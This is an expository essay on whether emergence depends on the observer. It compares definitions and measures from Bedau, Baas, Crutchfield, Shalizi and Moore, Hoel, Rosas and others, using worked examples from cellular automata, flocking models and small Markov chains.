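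Suppose two observers watch the same row under rule 146, starting from a typical random arrangement. One asks whether a certain cell will be black at tick 3,000, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out is to run the simulation. The other asks whether a certain block will be solid black at that tick, and can find out by checking 2,001 blocks in the starting row. The first property is plausibly weakly emergent and the second is not. These conclusions don't conflict, because Bedau's definition applies to a macrostate P and the observers have chosen different Ps. Once P, the rule and the starting row are fixed, whether a shortcut exists does not depend on the observer.

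The starting conditions have to be part of the question because the same pattern can arise in different ways. Huneman's example is a row of alternating black and white cells that all switch colour at every tick. If the row starts that way, anyone can predict its colours by checking whether the tick is odd or even. The same blinking can also be the final state of a model in which agents imitate their neighbours and settle into local norms, and predicting it may then require a simulation. Huneman concludes that emergence belongs primarily to processes rather than to patterns. An observer who saw only the last few ticks could not tell the two cases apart.

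Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether the choice of a coarse description is subjective or dictated by the system, and answered that "it is both". For example, if an observer of the traffic model wants a coarse description whose future can be predicted from its present state alone, the model's rule allows counting the cars in each pair of cells but rules out recording only the left cells. The rule also allows coarse descriptions with larger blocks and more states, and the observer has to choose among them.

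## Which definitions of emergence include an observer?

Bedau's definition does not include an observer, although someone still has to choose the macrostate it applies to. Several other researchers do include an observer in their definitions. They disagree about whether the observer contributes a way of measuring, a set of detectors, a feeling of surprise or a boundary around the system.

### Properties that the parts lack

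The mathematician Nils Baas proposed one of the most general definitions in 1994. As Baas and Emmeche (1997), in *On Emergence and Explanation*, present it, agents S₁, S₂ and so on interact and produce a whole, S. An observation mechanism, Obs, is any procedure that finds properties in things. A property P is emergent if:

P ∈ Obs(S), but P ∉ Obs(Sᵢ) for every agent Sᵢ

The procedure finds P in the whole but not in any part. For example, we can measure viscosity in water but not in a single water molecule.

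Whether a flock's alignment counts as emergent depends on how Obs is defined. Suppose Obs computes polarisation and reports "aligned" for any value above 0.65. A single bird always has a polarisation of 1, because there are no other headings to cancel its own. The flock's alignment is then not emergent, because every bird already has the property. If Obs reports "aligned" only for groups of two or more, the same flock's alignment is emergent. Once someone has specified Obs completely, however, the observer has no choices left to make.

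The definition also lets in some trivial cases. *Elements of a Theory of Simulation* uses a version of it, with the example of two independent coin flips. Their joint distribution counts as emergent because a single coin has no joint distribution, even though the coins don't affect each other. The paper argues that the observation function is no more arbitrary than the choice of objects and interactions. That is fair while someone is designing a model, but once the program is written, its agents and interactions are settled, and people can still observe it in many ways.

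Baas calls the emergence of a property P "deducible" if some computation can determine P from the agents, their interactions and the first observations of them, and "observational" if none can. The names are misleading because both kinds depend on Obs. Everything weakly emergent in Bedau's sense would be deducible, since a simulation is a computation.

Baas and Emmeche give the truth of a Gödel sentence as an example of observational emergence. A Gödel sentence is a true statement that a particular formal system cannot prove, but a stronger system can prove it. So this kind of emergence depends on the permitted methods of deduction as well as on Obs.

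*Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers* (2021) defines two kinds of emergence. The first, "observer-dependent" emergence, varies with the observer's formal knowledge but is robust to the choice of programming language, the method of measurement and errors in observation. The second kind persists whatever formal theory the observer uses. This independence from the observer is guaranteed only in the asymptotic limit, so the second definition is hard to apply to a simulation that ends after 5,000 ticks.

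### Detectors and shorter descriptions

*Detection and emergence* (Bonabeau and Dessalles, 1997) describes the observer as a set of detectors that each give a yes-or-no response. Some detectors take their input from others. For example, we recognise a word by its sounds, and can then forget the sounds.

C(S | D, T) is the complexity of a system S as described with detectors D and descriptive tools T. When another detector responds, we would expect the description to get longer, because there is more to report. Under this definition, emergence occurs when the description gets shorter instead, because the new response makes some of the lower-level ones redundant.

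Suppose an observer records the headings of eight birds to the nearest 10 degrees. There are 36 possible headings, so describing each bird takes about 5.2 bits and describing the flock takes about 41. If the observer also has a detector that responds when all eight birds share a heading, the description still takes about 41 bits while their headings differ. When the birds align, the observer only has to report one heading, which takes about 5 bits. An observer without the detector needs about 41 bits in both cases.

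This seems to make emergence too easy to claim, because anyone could invent a detector for one particular scatter of headings. Bonabeau and Dessalles partly answer this objection by including the detector's size in the complexity. A detector for one arbitrary scatter has to store all eight headings, so it adds about as much complexity as it removes unless that scatter recurs. They admit that the complexity a detector adds is not always easy to measure.

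They conclude that emergence takes place entirely on the observer's side: "Nothing would emerge anywhere in the absence of human observers". Their argument doesn't support a claim this strong, because their own examples include two different ways for a structure to appear. A satellite photograph can reveal a city's fractal layout because the detectors have changed, even though the city has not. In a self-organising system, the system can change while the detectors stay the same. When the eight birds align, the observer has already chosen the detectors, but the birds' behaviour determines when those detectors respond and the description gets shorter.

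They also accept computers, grammars and scientific models as idealised observers. If these count as observers, we can ask how long a description would be with a given set of detectors even if no person uses them.

### Surprise

In Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, the observer's reaction is part of the definition. The three computer scientists were worried that researchers were calling anything unexpected "emergent", and proposed a test with three conditions:

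- **Design:** someone built the system by describing local interactions in one language.
- **Observation:** an observer who knows the design describes the system's overall behaviour in a different language.
- **Surprise:** the link between the two is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

The four cases they tested include simulated wasps that place bricks according to a lookup table. The wasps pass because their nests look so much like real ones. Langton's ant also passes. It walks on a grid of black and white cells, painting each white cell black and turning right, and painting each black cell white and turning left. It eventually starts building a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends in one direction forever. A robot that avoids obstacles and seeks walls ends up following walls, which its designer had called emergent. This fails the test because anyone who knows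 the two behaviours can easily work out the result.

The fourth case is Reynolds's boids. They passed the test in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues think one could now say they fail, even though the boids haven't changed, because computer graphics has made the technique familiar. Ronald and colleagues modelled the test on Alan Turing's test for intelligence and offered it as a certification mark for their field, which is a more modest aim than a theory of what emergence is. In such a theory, this change of verdict would be a serious defect.

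Surprise also varies from person to person. Ronald and Sipper (2001) repeat that the test is how hard the observer finds it to connect the design with the behaviour, since people are easily surprised at first. This helps with conjuring tricks, but the result still depends on the observer's skill. The test would probably also exclude behaviour that researchers had predicted, such as the shift in mutation rates in Packard's model of evolution, although Bedau counts that shift as weakly emergent.

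Ronald and colleagues mention, as a possible improvement, having researchers write down their expectations before running the simulation. This would stop them from deciding afterwards that they had been surprised, though it wouldn't make surprise objective.

### Scope instead of level

Textbooks often describe emergent properties as appearing at a higher level. Ryan (2006), in *Emergence is coupled to scope, not level*, objects that this is circular, because people identify the levels by their emergent properties. He replaces levels with two features of a description, scope and resolution. Scope is the set of components and moments the description includes, and resolution is the finest distinction it can make.

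Suppose two descriptions have the same scope and differ only in resolution, such as a full map of a three-by-three patch of Life and a count of its live cells. Anyone with the map can work out the count, so every property of the coarse description is already present in the fine one. Ryan calls such properties "weak" and says they reflect "a limitation of the observer", even when the quickest way to get from the fine description to the coarse one is to run a simulation.

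Bedau would disagree about those cases, because he thinks no observer could avoid running the simulation. If so, it is more natural to treat the limitation as a fact about the system. Ryan's category combines these cases with ones where an observer just hasn't thought to count the cells.

"Novel" emergent properties appear only when the scope gets wider. One of Ryan's examples is a scheme for sharing a secret, which we can reduce to two coins. To hide a yes-or-no answer, we toss a coin and give the result to Alice. We give Bob the same result if the answer is yes and the opposite result if it is no. Each result alone looks like a fair coin toss and has no mutual information with the answer, however closely we examine it. Together, the two results give the whole answer, which is one bit.

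Scope also extends over time. Ryan shows that an observer needs P + 1 moments to see a cycle of P steps repeat, so an observer needs five successive ticks to see the glider's four-tick cycle repeat.

Ryan calls novel emergence at least partly "ontological", meaning it belongs to the system. Once we fix the property and the components, the smallest sets of components with that property are the same for every observer. The components are clear in a simulation but harder to settle in nature.

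Ryan's definition may still be too broad. He says that averages cannot be emergent, because they ignore how the components are organised, and that independent components cannot produce emergent properties at all. But if we pick one bird from each half of the flock that parted around a tree, their average velocity points due east, although neither bird flies that way. This would be true even if the two birds had never interacted. The pair has a property that neither bird has, which is all the definition requires. To exclude such cases, Ryan would have to add his remarks about organisation to the definition.

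### Patterns that the system uses

In the definitions so far, the observer can be outside the system. The physicist Crutchfield (1994) thinks this leaves out something important about flocks and markets. In *The Calculi of Emergence*, he distinguishes "pattern formation", in which an observer identifies organisation in a system, from "intrinsic emergence", in which the system itself uses the patterns that appear.

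In pattern formation, scientists look for shapes they already have in mind, such as spirals or vortices. Crutchfield compares them to someone who receives messages with a fixed codebook and treats any signal not in the book as noise. Scientists once denied that there were patterns in the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that produces travelling waves. He points out that the experiments behaved the same before and after people accepted the patterns.

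His example of intrinsic emergence is a market. Prices arise from the decisions of many traders, who then use the prices to decide what to produce and which shares to own, so the observer is part of the system. Baas and Emmeche also allow internal observers, such as the proteins in a cell membrane that recognise particular molecules outside the cell.

Intrinsic emergence removes one kind of dependence on an outside observer. Whether traders respond to the price does not depend on whether an economist is watching. In a simulated market, we can show the traders random numbers instead of the price, and if they trade differently, they were using the price. By the same standard, Reynolds's early boids used the centre of the whole flock, while his finished boids respond only to their neighbours. Using the centre is not enough for intrinsic emergence, though, because Crutchfield also expects the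 pattern to give the system an additional ability to process information.

An outside researcher still has to decide which part of the system to treat as the observer and what would count as that part having a "model" of its surroundings. Crutchfield says the designer of a simulated world may have to "excavate" such models from the agents' behaviour, for instance by checking whether the agents' responses are related to their environment and whether the agents have memory. To measure an increase in information processing, the researcher also needs a mathematical language for describing structure, and Crutchfield stresses that a regularity can be simple in one language and complicated in another. He calls defining structure "inherently subjective", although he hoped to reduce the guesswork with a method based on what he calls causal states.

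Under intrinsic emergence, whether agents use a pattern doesn't depend on an outside observer, but the description of the pattern still does. A researcher can therefore be wrong about the agents, either by overlooking a signal they rely on or by attributing to them a model they don't have.

### Four ways to make the same circle

The hardest case for an outside observer is one where different mechanisms produce exactly the same movements. Vega and Nowzari use their six circling agents to make this point. They describe four mechanisms that could be responsible and classify each by whether an agent's motion depends on the other agents:

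- **Rigid body:** the six "agents" are parts of one rotating object, like the ducks on a merry-go-round. There is only one thing, so there is no emergence.
- **Passive drift:** six separate objects float in a rotating current. An object at (x, y) has velocity (−y, x), wherever the others are. This is nominal emergence.
- **One-bit sensor:** each agent moves at a constant speed and detects only whether there is another agent in a cone in front of it. If there is, it turns left as sharply as it can, and otherwise it turns right. This is weak emergence.
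- **Controlled formation:** each agent measures its position relative to a target and to its neighbours, and follows a rule designed to produce an evenly spaced circle. This is also weak emergence.

The one-bit agents can produce the circle exactly. Suppose they turn at one radian per second and can see 1.5 units ahead in a cone 90 degrees wide. Each agent then always sees the next one, 30 degrees left of straight ahead, and keeps turning left around a circle of radius 1.

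"Nominal" and "weak" have slightly different meanings here than they do for Bedau. Once the agents are circling undisturbed, a short formula gives their positions at any later time, so those positions are not weakly emergent in his sense, whatever the mechanism. The process by which one-bit agents form a circle from a random start is a better candidate for weak emergence, because predicting it may require a simulation.

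Vega and Nowzari call only the one-bit group a swarm. They exclude the controlled group because its agents are "aware" of what they must do to form the circle. Similarly, Ryan thinks that emergence can happen under central control, but not if the controller already contains the property in question.

An observer cannot tell from positions alone which mechanism is at work. On this circle, an agent at (x, y) has velocity (−y, x) in all four cases. The mechanisms differ in what an agent would have done if the others had been somewhere else, which the recording doesn't show. Vega and Nowzari generalise this into the proposition that a different system could always produce the same observable behaviour through a lower type of emergence. For weak and nominal emergence, the reason is that a programmer can write new agents that replay a recording of interacting agents, each following its own script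 and ignoring the rest.

A longer recording can still rule out some explanations. In one of Vega and Nowzari's simulations, agents started at random and took about 100 seconds to form a circle. A script could produce that motion, but a rigid body could not, and neither could the rotating current, which keeps every object at its original distance from the centre.

### Is emergence "ultimately subjective"?

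Vega and Nowzari conclude that emergence and swarms are "ultimately subjective". Two people can watch the same agents at the same time and disagree about the type of emergence, or about whether there is any, because they have different beliefs about the mechanism.

This shows that their judgements depend on what they know, but not that the mechanism does. If one person thinks the agents are reacting to each other and another thinks they are bolted to a turntable, at least one of them is wrong. Vega and Nowzari define their types by the agents' actual dynamics, so whoever is wrong about the dynamics has also misidentified the type.

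Someone who can interfere with the agents can learn more about them than someone who only watches. Vega and Nowzari note that systems which look alike can behave very differently when disturbed. The table shows what should happen if we either push one agent 0.2 units towards the centre without turning it or remove one agent. It assumes the speeds and fields of view given above, and also includes agents that follow a script of timed velocities.

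| Mechanism | Push one agent inwards | Remove one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid body | all six move | the other five carry on |
| Passive drift | it follows a smaller circle around the same centre | the other five carry on |
| One-bit sensor | it follows a circle of the same size around a new centre | the agent behind the gap starts turning right |
| Controlled formation | it returns to the original circle | the other five spread out |
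| Script | it follows a circle of the same size around a new centre | the other five carry on |

The push distinguishes all the mechanisms from one another except the one-bit sensor and the script, and removing an agent distinguishes those two. A more elaborate script could imitate the one-bit agents in both tests, so no finite set of experiments rules out every alternative. The same limit applies to hidden mechanisms throughout science, and scientists don't usually conclude that those mechanisms are subjective. In a simulation, the researcher can also read the program.

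Vega and Nowzari are more moderate in places than their conclusion suggests. They agree that it makes little sense for a system's classification to change as we learn more about it, and they sensibly propose that people state the knowledge behind a classification. "Weakly emergent, as far as we can tell from the positions" is a claim about the evidence, so two people with different evidence can both be right to make different claims of this kind.

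Other disagreements would survive even if everyone knew the mechanism. Vega and Nowzari compare a murmuration of starlings with a light show in which 400 drones form the image of a bird. They report that engineers tend to call the drones a swarm and biologists tend not to, because engineers look at the result and biologists at the process behind it. To settle this, the two groups would have to agree on a definition of "swarm", since they could know exactly how every drone is controlled and still disagree.

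## Can the dynamics select the right description?

If some variables predict a system's future much better than others, the dynamics give every observer the same reason to prefer them. Observers might then not need to settle the choice of variables by convention, as they do the meaning of "swarm". Several methods based on this idea rule out many poor descriptions, but each requires the observer to specify something first, such as what to predict or how to score the results.

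### Causal states

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore (2003) argue that the macroscopic variables of physics, such as temperature and pressure, are both facts about matter and reflections of what people can measure. An observer first picks some observables, the quantities to record and predict. The dynamics then determine which further distinctions the observer needs to predict those quantities as well as possible.

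Take a system that cycles through three states, A, B, C, A and so on, and an observer who cannot tell A from B. If the observer writes 0 for "A or B" and 1 for C, the record is:

0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 …

A 1 is always followed by a 0. But a 0 is followed by another 0 if the system was in A and by a 1 if it was in B, so the present observation is not always enough to predict the next one. Looking one step further back removes the doubt:

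| Last two observations | Actual state | Next observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | A | 0 |
| 0, then 0 | B | 1 |
| 0, then 1 | C | 0 |

The observer has recovered three predictive states from a record with only two symbols. These are the system's causal states for that record. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

Pr(future | history 1) = Pr(future | history 2)

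The definition of causal states comes from computational mechanics, which Crutchfield hoped would reduce the guesswork in describing structure. Any set of states that predicts the record equally well either matches the causal states or subdivides them. For each choice of observables, the causal states are therefore the unique coarsest description that predicts optimally. They are also Markovian, so an observer who knows the present causal state cannot predict better by also knowing earlier ones.

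In some systems the causal states are coarser than the observables. The rod-shaped molecules in a nematic liquid crystal line up, but their two ends are equivalent, so an observer who records which way each rod points can merge opposite directions without predicting any worse. When the causal states are finer than the observables, as in the three-state cycle, the observer can keep past observations or measure another variable. For example, a ferromagnet's response depends on the magnetic fields it has been in before, but an observer who measures its present magnetisation can ignore those past fields.

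The observer still has to choose the observables and the time between observations since, as Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions". Someone who records only "the system is in A, B or C" gets a perfectly predictable record with a single causal state. Someone who looks at every third tick sees the same state each time. In Shalizi and Moore's example, an observer measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. By the next reading, the molecules have mixed so thoroughly that the previous one is useless for prediction.

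Even when the causal states are unique, they may be impractical. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-state system, to which we add illustrative numbers. States a and b each lead to a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. State c leads to a with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays put. If an observer records only whether the system is in a, the chance that it returns to a at the next step is 25% after one step away, 16% after two and 12% after three. The chance keeps falling towards 10% without reaching it, so each length of absence is a separate causal state, and there are infinitely many of them.

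### Predictive efficiency

Shalizi and Moore also use causal states to define emergence. The statistical complexity, C, is the number of bits needed to specify the present causal state. The predictive information, E, is the mutual information between the past and the future. The predictive efficiency, E/C, is the share of the stored information that helps with prediction. A coarse description emerges from a finer one if its predictive efficiency is higher. Crutchfield suggested the name "submergence" for cases where it is lower.

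Their example is a cubic centimetre of argon with a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms. The only macro variable that can still vary is the internal energy.

| | Internal energy | Microstate |
|---|---|---|
| Time step | 1 millisecond | 1 nanosecond |
| Statistical complexity (C) | 33.3 bits | 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits |
| New uncertainty per step | 4.4 bits | 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits |
| Predictive information (E) | 28.9 bits | 3.3 × 10²⁰ bits |
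| Predictive efficiency (E/C) | 0.87 | 0.5 |

The two time steps differ by a factor of a million. Shalizi and Moore point out that this puts the internal energy at a disadvantage, because it has to be predicted much further ahead. With nanosecond steps the internal energy's efficiency would be almost 1, and with millisecond steps the microstate's would be almost 0. The internal energy is more efficient at either time step, but the efficiencies depend on which time step the observer picks.

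The definition works less well for deterministic simulations. In the Game of Life on a finite grid, the present microstate determines the next one, so the microstate's efficiency is already 1. No macro variable can have a higher efficiency, so nothing in Life, including gliders, emerges from the full microstate in this sense. The definition is more useful for simulations with noise, such as the Vicsek model, and for physical systems that people can measure only roughly.

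### Effective information

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and two colleagues proposed looking for the description with the strongest causal relationships. They measured causal strength by effective information. An observer sets the system to each of its states equally often, lets it run for one step each time, and calculates the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that followed.

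Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, breaks effective information into three parts:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

Here n is the number of states. Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor and 0 if the successors are completely random. Degeneracy is 1 if all states lead to the same successor and 0 if all successors are equally likely overall.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it jumps to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in 4. If an observer sets the system to each state a quarter of the time, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so the uncertainty about it is 2 bits. Knowing which state was set leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty for states 1 to 3 and none for state 4, or 1.19 bits on average. The effective information is the difference between 2 bits and 1.19 bits, which is 0.81 bits.

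The observer can then group the states and repeat the calculation, treating the members of each group as equally likely:

| Description | What each state or group does | Effective information |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 separately | 1 to 3 jump at random among themselves; 4 stays put | 0.81 bits |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | each group always leads to itself | 1 bit |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | each group leads to itself two-thirds of the time | 0.08 bits |

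Hoel uses the term "causal emergence" for cases where a coarse description scores higher than the microstates, as the grouping {1, 2, 3} and {4} does here. The grouping into pairs scores badly because {3, 4} combines two states that behave differently. Both coarse descriptions have two groups, so the difference between their scores comes from the dynamics.

However, the gain from 0.81 bits to 1 bit depends on how often the observer sets each state. Before grouping, the observer sets state 4 a quarter of the time. After grouping, state 4 is one of two groups, so the observer sets it half the time. If the observer kept setting it a quarter of the time, the grouped description would also have 0.81 bits. In general, no grouping can have more mutual information than the microstates if the observer sets each microstate as often after grouping as before, because grouping only discards information.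 Hoel acknowledges that critics, including Frederick Eberhardt, Lin Lin Lee and Scott Aaronson, have objected to the uniform interventions, which set every state in a description equally often.

Another objection is that a group can average over distinct causes. Suppose we change the example so that state 3 leads to state 4 a tenth of the time, and otherwise to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The group {1, 2, 3} now leads to {4} about 3% of the time, although the chance is zero from states 1 and 2 and 10% from state 3. An observer who sets the system to the group will therefore get different results depending on which member they use. Even so, the grouped description has 0.89 bits of effective information, compared with 0.73 for the separate states.

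### Causal emergence 2.0

Hoel replies to the first objection that each scale needs its own set of interventions. To find out what a light switch does, we compare "up" with "down" and give them equal weight, regardless of how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position.

He also changed the measure in version 2.0 to make it depend less on this assumption. He removed the factor log₂ n and scored a description by determinism minus degeneracy, or by a related measure of how sufficient and necessary the causes are. He still recommends uniform interventions but says that coarse descriptions can score higher without them.

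The four-state example supports this. With uniform interventions, the separate states score 0.41 and the grouped description scores 1. The grouped description still scores 0.81 if the observer sets state 4 only a quarter of the time, but both descriptions then have 0.81 bits of mutual information. The grouped one scores higher only because the new measure divides this by 1 bit, the most that two groups could provide, instead of the 2 bits that four states could provide. Like predictive efficiency, the new score measures how well a description uses its states, not how much information it provides.

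The 2013 measure and the new one can give different results for the same system. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and the system jumps at random within whichever group it starts in. The effective information is 1 bit for both the separate states and the groups, so the 2013 measure shows no causal emergence. The new measure gives the groups 1 and the separate states 0.33. Hoel counts this as a case of causal emergence that the 2013 measure missed. An observer who preferred the 2013 measure could reply that the groups provide no extra information, and the dynamics cannot determine which measure to use.

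To avoid misleading averages, Hoel also rejects any grouping that is inconsistent with the lower-scale dynamics. He starts the system in every possible state and compares the predictions at the two scales over five steps. Any difference rules the grouping out. This would exclude {1, 2, 3} in the modified example. But Jansma and Hoel (2025) dropped this requirement in *Engineering Emergence*. They report that it made no significant difference to their results but do not show the data.

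Version 2.0 also drops the search for a single best description. A computer's circuits, machine code and operating system, for example, all seem useful for explaining what it does. Jansma and Hoel score every possible grouping of a system's states and keep those that score higher than every grouping that splits them further. They tried this on a system with five states: one where it starts, two that it cycles between and two where it ends up. Only five of the 52 possible descriptions remained, including the ungrouped states. The one that separated the start, cycle and end states added the most to the score.

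Jansma and Hoel also designed seven-state systems in which only one of the 877 possible descriptions adds anything to the score of the separate states, so the method does select a single coarse description. But the number of possible descriptions grows so quickly with the number of states that checking them all soon becomes impossible. Eight states already have 4,140, and for systems with 40 states they could search only part of the range. Even a three-by-three patch of Life has 512 microstates, far too many for a full search.

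The method also assumes that the observer has already defined the microstates and the time step and knows every transition probability, which is more realistic for a small simulation than for a real flock. The observer must also decide which kinds of coarse-graining to consider. *An Exact Theory of Causal Emergence for Linear Stochastic Iteration Systems* (2024) considers only linear maps, which multiply each micro variable by a fixed number and add the results. Such a search could find a flock's average velocity but not its polarisation, which involves scaling every velocity to length 1.

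### Macro variables that predict themselves

In *Dynamical independence*, Barnett and Seth (2021) instead call a macro variable emergent if it behaves like a dynamical system "in its own right". This means that once the variable's own past is known, the microstate's past does not help predict its future. Their measure, dynamical dependence, is the amount of extra information the microstate's past provides, and it is zero for a fully independent variable.

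An observer can use this measure to search for variables. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposed trying many candidate functions of the microstate and choosing those with the least dependence on it. It also notes that several macro variables may be more independent as a set than each is alone, so testing them one at a time could miss a good description.

The record 0 0 1 0 0 1 passes the test because its own history is enough to predict it perfectly. But if the observer remembers only the latest observation, knowing the actual state adds an average of two-thirds of a bit of information per step. The result therefore depends on how much memory the observer allows.

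Rosas and colleagues give an example of a description that fails however long the observer's memory is. From state 1 or 3, a system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. From state 2 or 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. The observer records 1 and 2 as "A", and 3 and 4 as "B". If the system starts in a random state, the record looks exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. But anyone who can see the microstate knows the next letter for certain, because 1 and 3 always lead to A, and 2 and 4 always lead to B.

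This record has only one causal state, since no history helps to predict the next letter. Under Shalizi and Moore's procedure, there would therefore be nothing to predict. Causal states give the best predictions possible from the chosen observations alone, but someone with access to the microstate may predict much better. Researchers who run a simulation have this access, so they can check whether the microstate helps to predict a variable that looks random at the group level.

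Rosas and colleagues combine the two approaches. They work out which distinctions are needed to predict a macro variable, first from its own history and then from the history of the microstate. This lets them define three kinds of closure:

- **Informational closure:** the macro variable's history predicts its future as well as the microstate's history does. This is the condition that Barnett and Seth proposed.
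- **Causal closure:** the two histories produce equivalent causal states for predicting the macro variable.
- **Computational closure:** the causal states that the macro variable's own history produces are a coarse-graining of the microstate's causal states.

They prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. For a macro variable computed from the present microstate, either one also implies computational closure. Computational closure doesn't imply the other two, however. The record that looks like coin tosses is computationally closed, because its single causal state is a coarse-graining of any set of states, but it is not informationally closed.

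Rosas and colleagues compare a causally closed variable to software. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what each electron in the computer is doing. In one of their examples, simulated agents move between locations, as in models of refugee movements. If the chance of leaving a place and the choice of destination depend only on the locations, the number of agents in each place is enough to predict future counts. A researcher can then simulate the counts alone, which takes far less computation when there are many agents and few locations.

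This works because the agents are interchangeable. If each one had its own destination, two runs could start with the same counts and have different counts later. Counts of agents that share a heading, like those Minati uses, have a similar problem. In the Vicsek model, a particle's next heading depends on which particles are nearby, so the number of particles with each heading is generally not enough to predict the numbers at the next step.

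### Too many closed descriptions

Closure rules out many variables, but it also allows some that few observers would want. A macro variable that never changes is closed. A part of the microstate that contains only fresh random numbers is also closed, because neither its past nor the rest of the system helps predict it. Rosas and colleagues can identify both as trivial because each has only one causal state.

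Other closed variables are harder to dismiss. In rule 150, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. If the row is joined into a ring, each black cell affects three cells at the next step, so the total number of black cells stays either odd or even for ever. This parity is therefore a closed variable with two causal states. It is also perfectly predictable, but an observer can learn almost nothing from it about the pattern in the row. Someone who wants to know about the pattern needs a reason other than closure to reject this variable.

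Hoel argues that closure only identifies valid summaries of a system, and that a separate measure of causation is needed to find the ones that add something. Rosas and colleagues arrange the closed descriptions in a hierarchy and group together those that perform the same computation, without trying to select a single best one. This can be difficult for a large system, because estimating the causal states takes a lot of data.

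Other researchers select descriptions by irreversibility, the extent to which a process looks different when it runs backwards. *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility* (2025) reports a test on recordings of neurons in a mouse's hippocampus. The method used no information about the mouse's behaviour, yet it grouped the neurons into larger units that were each active when the mouse was in a particular place. This is good evidence that the dynamics can lead to a description that scientists find meaningful for other reasons. But the method cannot choose between groupings in the original four-state example, where every jump is as likely as its reverse and all groupings therefore have zero irreversibility. Effective information, by contrast, clearly favours {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

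In *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, Liu and Zhang (2026) define emergence so that any claim of it must name both a coarse-graining and the attribute it improves, such as effective information. Searching for the best coarse-graining reduces the observer's influence, but someone must first choose the attribute and decide which coarse-grainings to allow. Even then, the best one may not improve on the microstates, and several may be equally good.

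The A, B, C cycle has a tie of this kind. To describe it with two states, one can merge A with B, B with C, or C with A. The cycle looks the same from each state, so no criterion based only on the dynamics can favour one of these three descriptions.

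## Do numerical measures of emergence remove the choice?

Most numerical measures of emergence score a macro variable that someone has already picked, such as the centre of a flock. This makes the choice easier to criticise, because anyone can score a different variable on the same recording. But the score also depends on the observer's choices of what counts as a part, how far ahead to predict and which runs to include in the recording.

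### A separate score for each attribute

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2011), in *Quantitative Emergence*, treat emergence as a fall in entropy. The observer picks one attribute of the agents, such as heading, divides its possible values into bins and finds the share of agents in each bin. The entropy is then:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of agents in the first bin, and so on. The score is the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, leaving out any change from switching to a different level of detail.

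Suppose eight birds start in eight different squares of a field, facing eight different ways. Position and heading each have an entropy of 3 bits. If the birds all turn north but stay in their squares, the entropy of heading falls by 3 bits and the entropy of position doesn't change. If they instead crowd into one square and keep their different headings, the reverse happens. An observer who wants a single answer has to decide which attribute matters.

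Subtracting the final entropy from the initial entropy excludes order that the programmer imposed from the beginning, which is an advantage over counting agents that share a value. In the Vicsek model, for example, every particle always has the same speed, so the entropy of speed is zero throughout and the difference is zero.

The width of the bins matters more. Suppose eight birds start with two at each of the headings 5, 15, 25 and 35 degrees, and later four head at 35 degrees and four at 45.

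| Bins | Entropy before | Entropy after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° wide, starting at 0° | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 40° wide, starting at 0° | 0 bits | 1 bit | −1 bit |

The birds have become more ordered when measured with narrow bins, but less ordered when measured with wide ones. In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Heylighen make the general point that a change of "graining" can make the same system look self-organising or self-disorganising.

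### Predicting the centre of a flock

An entropy score compares two moments and ignores how the system got from one to the other. The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, used whole time series instead. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past improves predictions of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Seth calls a macro variable G-emergent if it meets two conditions:

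- **Dependence:** the agents' past helps to predict the macro variable, even when its own past is known.
- **Autonomy:** the macro variable's own past helps to predict it, even when the agents' past is known.

Seth tested the measure on simulated boids, as he had an earlier version in *Measuring emergence via nonlinear Granger causality*. The macro variable was the flock's centre of mass, the average position of all the boids. He reported both emergence and downward causation.

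Two features of this test make the result less surprising. First, its boids steer towards the centre of the whole flock, as in Reynolds's abandoned early program. The programmer had therefore already given the agents the chosen macro variable, so we would expect it to help predict what they do.

The other concerns autonomy. If an observer knows the complete microstate, the centre of mass adds no information, because the observer can compute it from the microstate. A macro variable like this can be autonomous only relative to an incomplete record of the agents or an imperfect method of prediction. G-emergence therefore partly measures what the observer's model of the agents leaves out.

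### The whole against the agents one by one

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, avoid this problem by setting a lower bar. A macro variable V does not have to predict better than the whole microstate, which is impossible. It only has to predict better than the agents taken separately:

Ψ = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − [I(X₁,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) + … + I(X_N,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)]

I stands for mutual information. The first term measures how much information V gives about its own next value, and the terms in brackets measure how much each agent alone gives about that value. If Ψ is positive, the paper calls V causally emergent. Here, as in Seth's work, "causal" refers to prediction.

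The paper's simplest example uses bits whose parity tends to persist. Suppose there are three bits, which start at random. The system redraws all three at each step, but an even number of 1s stays even and an odd number stays odd. So 011 can become 000, 011, 101 or 110, each with probability 1/4.

| Macro variable | Information about its own next value | Sum over the three bits | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
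| Parity (even or odd) | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Majority value | 0.05 bits | 0 | 0.05 bits |
| The first bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

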